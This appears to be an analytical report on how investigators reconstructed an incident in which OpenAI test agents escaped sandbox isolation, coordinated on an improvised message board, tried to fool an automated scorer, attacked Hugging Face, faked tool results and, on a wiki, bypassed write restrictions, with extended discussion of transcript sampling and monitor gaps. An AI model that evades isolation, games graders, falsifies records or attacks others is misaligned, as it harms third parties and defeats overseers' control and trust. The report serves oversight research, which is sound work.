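In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into a program by using a particular security flaw. Each agent had its own task and sandbox, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. But agents found that they could leave messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents used this unauthorised message board, and by July 13 they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Many of them had tasks with no solution, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for information about the scorer.

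Like A and B in the shared repository, these agents had separate tasks and interacted only through a shared resource. OpenAI still had both the board and the agents' transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues examined them during three visits to its offices. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

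### The board and the transcripts

The investigators' first source was a copy of the board that OpenAI made on July 20. It held about 20 million entries, and 1.2 million of them began with "zz", the prefix the agents used for messages. Most of these were fragments of files, and reassembling them left about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. The investigators checked the remaining 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like intentional communication.

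The second source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. The two sources answer different questions about a message:

| | Copy of the board | Writer's transcript | Reader's transcript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the message said | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who wrote it | Only the name the writer used | Yes | Only the name the writer used |
| Why | No | Yes, from the reasoning | No |
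| Who read it | No | No | Yes |
| What the reader did next | Only what the reader posted | No | Yes |

### Two ways to choose the transcripts

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the flaws the agents used. For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts using a much simpler search, in effect for the name of a shared resource. It included every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that contained the board's location on the server followed by "zz".

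The first set covered little of the attack. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned Hugging Face, and found the writers of only three of those 15 in the 285 transcripts. A more detailed search by OpenAI found the writers of six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It found the writers of 25 percent but estimated the true share at roughly 30 percent.

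The 285 transcripts were 22 percent of the eventual 1,300. A random draw of 285 from the 1,300 would have covered almost as much of the attack as they did. If all 285 had come from attackers of average activity, they would have covered about 41 percent of it. The search for intrusion helped pick out board users from tens of thousands of runs, but it was a poor way to collect the whole group. Agents that advised others or passed on what they had found may have left fewer of the signs that OpenAI searched for.

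If the first set was as likely to lack a message's reader as its writer, it held both sides of only 6 to 9 percent of attack messages with a single reader. The larger set contained the writer's action for 93 percent of messages, so under the same assumption it held both sides of about 86 percent.

The missing transcripts also led the investigators to misread the messages they had. The agent that started the board and the one that later did the most to organise it both had names beginning with "PHASEONE". Until the third visit, the investigators thought this referred to a project phase. They didn't know whether each name on the board belonged to one agent. With the larger set, they could trace almost any message to its writer and found that the names were usually consistent.

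### Checking for missing writers

To measure the coverage of the full set, the investigators drew another 100 random messages, leaving out files. AI agents then searched every transcript for the action that had written each message:

| Result | Messages |
| --- | --- |
| Found the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely writer, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Found the writer, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
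| Found the likely writer but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found the agent that probably wrote a script that posted the message | 1 |
| Found no writer | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, so one count must be wrong. In their text, Wijk and colleagues give 93 messages with a known action, six with only a known writer and one with neither. They conclude that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90 percent of it.

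A sample of 100 messages gives only rough estimates of these figures. If the investigators found the writer for 99 of the 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share is about 94.6 to nearly 100 percent, and if they found 93, it is 86 to 97 percent. A separate estimate supports the second figure. It suggests that resets erased 3 to 4 percent of what the agents did after finding the board.

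This check was possible only because the board was a record separate from the transcripts. The investigators also built a larger database by having a model pick out the most important messages that each agent wrote or read, then matching writes to reads. It contained about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, more than the true total, partly because it included some that agents had tried and failed to post. Because this database was built from the transcripts, it could not reveal whether any transcripts were missing. An operator with only a sample of transcripts would have the same problem unless it also kept a short entry for every exchange.

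The check also covers writers better than readers, because an agent that only read the board would not appear in a sample of messages. A chart in the web version of the report by Wijk and colleagues does separate agents that had only read the board from those that had written to it. The search by name could find the agents that only read because their transcripts contained the board's location.

### What was still missing

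OpenAI estimated that the board carried at least 95 percent of the unauthorised communication on the package server. Wijk and colleagues found this plausible but did not check it carefully. A smaller board had started five hours earlier elsewhere on the server, and some agents exchanged files through outside services. An operator who used the main board's name as the sampling key would have missed any agents that used only these channels.

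An agent's container, the isolated environment it ran in, sometimes reverted to an earlier state. This erased the latest part of the agent's transcript and its memory of that part, but not the messages it had already posted. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but could not remember sending. The board and the transcripts of agents that read those messages therefore held evidence that was lost on the writer's side.

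The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which a reviewer needs to tell whether an agent read a plan before or after it acted. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 percent of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered easy cases.

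**Altered records.** At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained tool results that agents had faked. The agents believed a grader would read their transcripts, although OpenAI had not set one up. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the transcripts also showed the agents preparing them. More careful fakes could have escaped notice. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That conflicts with the investigators' finding unless the two statements refer to different logs or different runs.

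The copy of the board may also be incomplete. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed. But by July 19, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had enough control over the server's systems to delete messages fairly easily.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts

The investigation used $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read every transcript twelve times, looking for a different kind of behaviour each time, such as attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents or deceiving people. They also used it to trace messages and follow up on what these searches found.

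The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check. One reader missed a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so their summaries may be too charitable. In a post quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Greenblatt described the AI analysis as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfidant, or really hard to understand."

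GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models whose agents had used the board. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to protect other agents, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

What the readers found depended heavily on what they searched for. An early search for deception missed the faked tool results. A later search for tampering found the 96 transcripts but missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the board. The chance of recognising something from one transcript (*d*<sub>1</sub>) can therefore be high for a message board's existence and much lower for a particular trick the agents shared on it.

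### What a 1 percent sample would have kept

If OpenAI had independently given each transcript a 1 percent chance of being kept, and had no copy of the board, it would have had hundreds of transcripts, about 12 of them from the 1,196 agents whose transcripts matched the search. Reading those 12 would have cost about $3,700 at the investigation's average rate.

The operator would almost certainly have found out that the board existed. The chance of keeping no participant's transcript is 0.99<sup>1,196</sup>, or about 6 in a million. Every participant's transcript contains the board's location, and many agents commented on their discovery in plain words. If the board's name had been the sampling key, the chance of finding out would have been only 1 percent.

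An operator who read the sampled transcripts while the agents were still running might have noticed the board early. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on it, so a 1 percent sample would have had a 41 percent chance of including at least one of them. After six hours there were 76 agents, and the chance was 53 percent. When the attack escalated, 533 agents were active on the board, and the chance was over 99 percent.

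Reconstructing the conversations would have been much harder. Of the 63,363 messages that the investigators could classify, the operator would have had the writer's transcript for about 634. If each message had one intended reader, the operator would have had both the writer's and the reader's transcripts for about six. Only 24,778 messages were visibly addressed to or from a named agent, though Wijk and colleagues consider this a significant undercount. The operator would have had both transcripts for two or three of those messages.

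But if each pair of agents exchanged ten of the 24,778 messages, there would be about a 78 percent chance that the operator had no complete exchange.

Many messages were open to everyone, and the formula for one sender and many readers gives higher numbers for those:

| Readers of each message | Messages with the writer's transcript and at least one reader's |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 61 |
| 100 | 402 |
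| 1,000 | 634 |

Which row applies depends on what counts as reading a message. By the evening of July 9, a list of the board's top-level entries took up 14 megabytes, so an agent could have been shown thousands of messages and used only a few. In their database, the investigators counted a message as read only if the agent did something significant with it. Agents later set up mailboxes to avoid the long list. They sent about 19,500 messages through these mailboxes, most of which probably had few readers.

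OpenAI could also have improved the sample with information it had before the runs began. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI had kept 4.5 percent of the runs on those 198 tasks and none of the others, it would have had the same number of transcripts but about 50 participants instead of 12. This estimate assumes that OpenAI spread the runs evenly over the tasks and that 93 percent of the participants also had unsolved tasks.

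### Who directed whom

Wijk and colleagues also took a random sample of 30 transcripts. In nine of them, the agent had received assignments that came, directly or through other agents, from the second PHASEONE agent. That suggests this one agent influenced about 30 percent of the participants, though with so small a sample the true share could be from about 15 to 49 percent. If it was 30 percent, a sample of 12 would have included at least one agent it had influenced 99 percent of the time.

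But the investigators could follow each assignment back to its source because they had nearly all the other transcripts. An operator with only 12 transcripts would see an agent accept an order from another agent but would usually have no transcript from the agent that gave it. If the order had passed through one other agent, the chance of having all three transcripts would be one in a million. The operator might correctly conclude that someone was organising the work but not learn who, or might blame an agent that was only passing on instructions.

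Many messages on the board named their sender and recipient, which helps identify both sides of an exchange. But anyone could post under any name, and on July 13 one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, only 19 agents had done so, and they had signed 429 messages, less than 1 percent of the total. For unsigned messages, the writer's transcript is the best evidence of who wrote them.

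The transcript of the agent that reads a message shows whether an instruction in it had any effect. In one case, an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a dataset. Another agent vetoed this, and its reasoning shows that it considered the email social engineering, meaning tricking a person into giving access. The first agent's reasoning shows that it accepted the veto. A reviewer with only the board would have seen the request and the veto, but not the reason for the veto or whether the first agent obeyed it.

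The transcripts of agents that read the board also suggest that orders explain only part of the attack. An AI reviewer examined 100 agents that joined during the hour when the most agents did so. It found that only 25 joined partly because of an assignment or an agreed division of labour, while 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. The investigators did not check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, most of these agents joined because the attack suited their own goal, and a search for chains of command would have missed much of the coordination.

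### The alarm that might have come earlier

OpenAI claims that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's timeline, a Hugging Face server first exposed internal data early on July 11, so the alert would have come by early July 10. The monitor checks an agent's reasoning, tool actions and sequence of activity for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around security. OpenAI does not say that it compares transcripts from different agents.

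This fits the evidence that one participant's transcript was usually enough to reveal the board. If the claim is right, OpenAI did not need records of both sides to raise the alarm, but it needed a monitor to read the transcripts. Before the incident, it had mostly used such monitors on its staff's coding agents, not on research runs like these.

The claim is still weaker evidence than a test on new cases would be. OpenAI made it after learning what had happened, gave no false-alarm rate, and did not ask Wijk and colleagues to verify it. The monitor also relies on AI models to read reasoning, and Fortune points out that the investigators found such models unreliable at this.

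An alarm also has to lead to action. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a security tool flagged unusual network activity at OpenAI. According to OpenAI, staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server as an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Transcripts from both sides might have helped them judge how many agents took part and what they were planning, though neither report shows that anyone asked for them.

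### Eighteen thousand posts without transcripts

Outside analysts studying another case had almost the opposite records. collusion.wiki (2026) presents about 18,000 public posts by AI agents, most of them on a little-used German-language wiki. The agents had timed research tasks and were allowed to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to post anyway, and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Activity began in late May, rose sharply on June 16 and largely stopped on June 22. The analysts believe these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

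The records contain almost every message but none of the agents' reasoning. That OpenAI ran the agents is an inference, though a well-supported one. Many agents used names that referred to OpenAI, and 98.5 percent of about 17,000 edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. The analysts could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing. Some deleted pages cannot be recovered because the wikis did not save very short edits.

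The posts contain more than 3,700 names the agents gave themselves. Transcripts from the July incident showed that a name usually belonged to one agent. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether this was also true on the wiki, so the number of agents could be higher or lower than 3,700.

Unlike the copy of the July board, the wiki's visitor logs contain some evidence about readers. Within minutes of a new post, the page usually received requests from addresses that OpenAI lists for its web-browsing tool. This suggests that agents were reading one another's posts, but the addresses don't show which agent read which post.

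In one exchange, an agent posted a way around its network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another agent wrote that the method had worked. The public record includes both posts, but investigators would need the second agent's transcript to tell whether it had tried the method and whether it learned of it from the first post.
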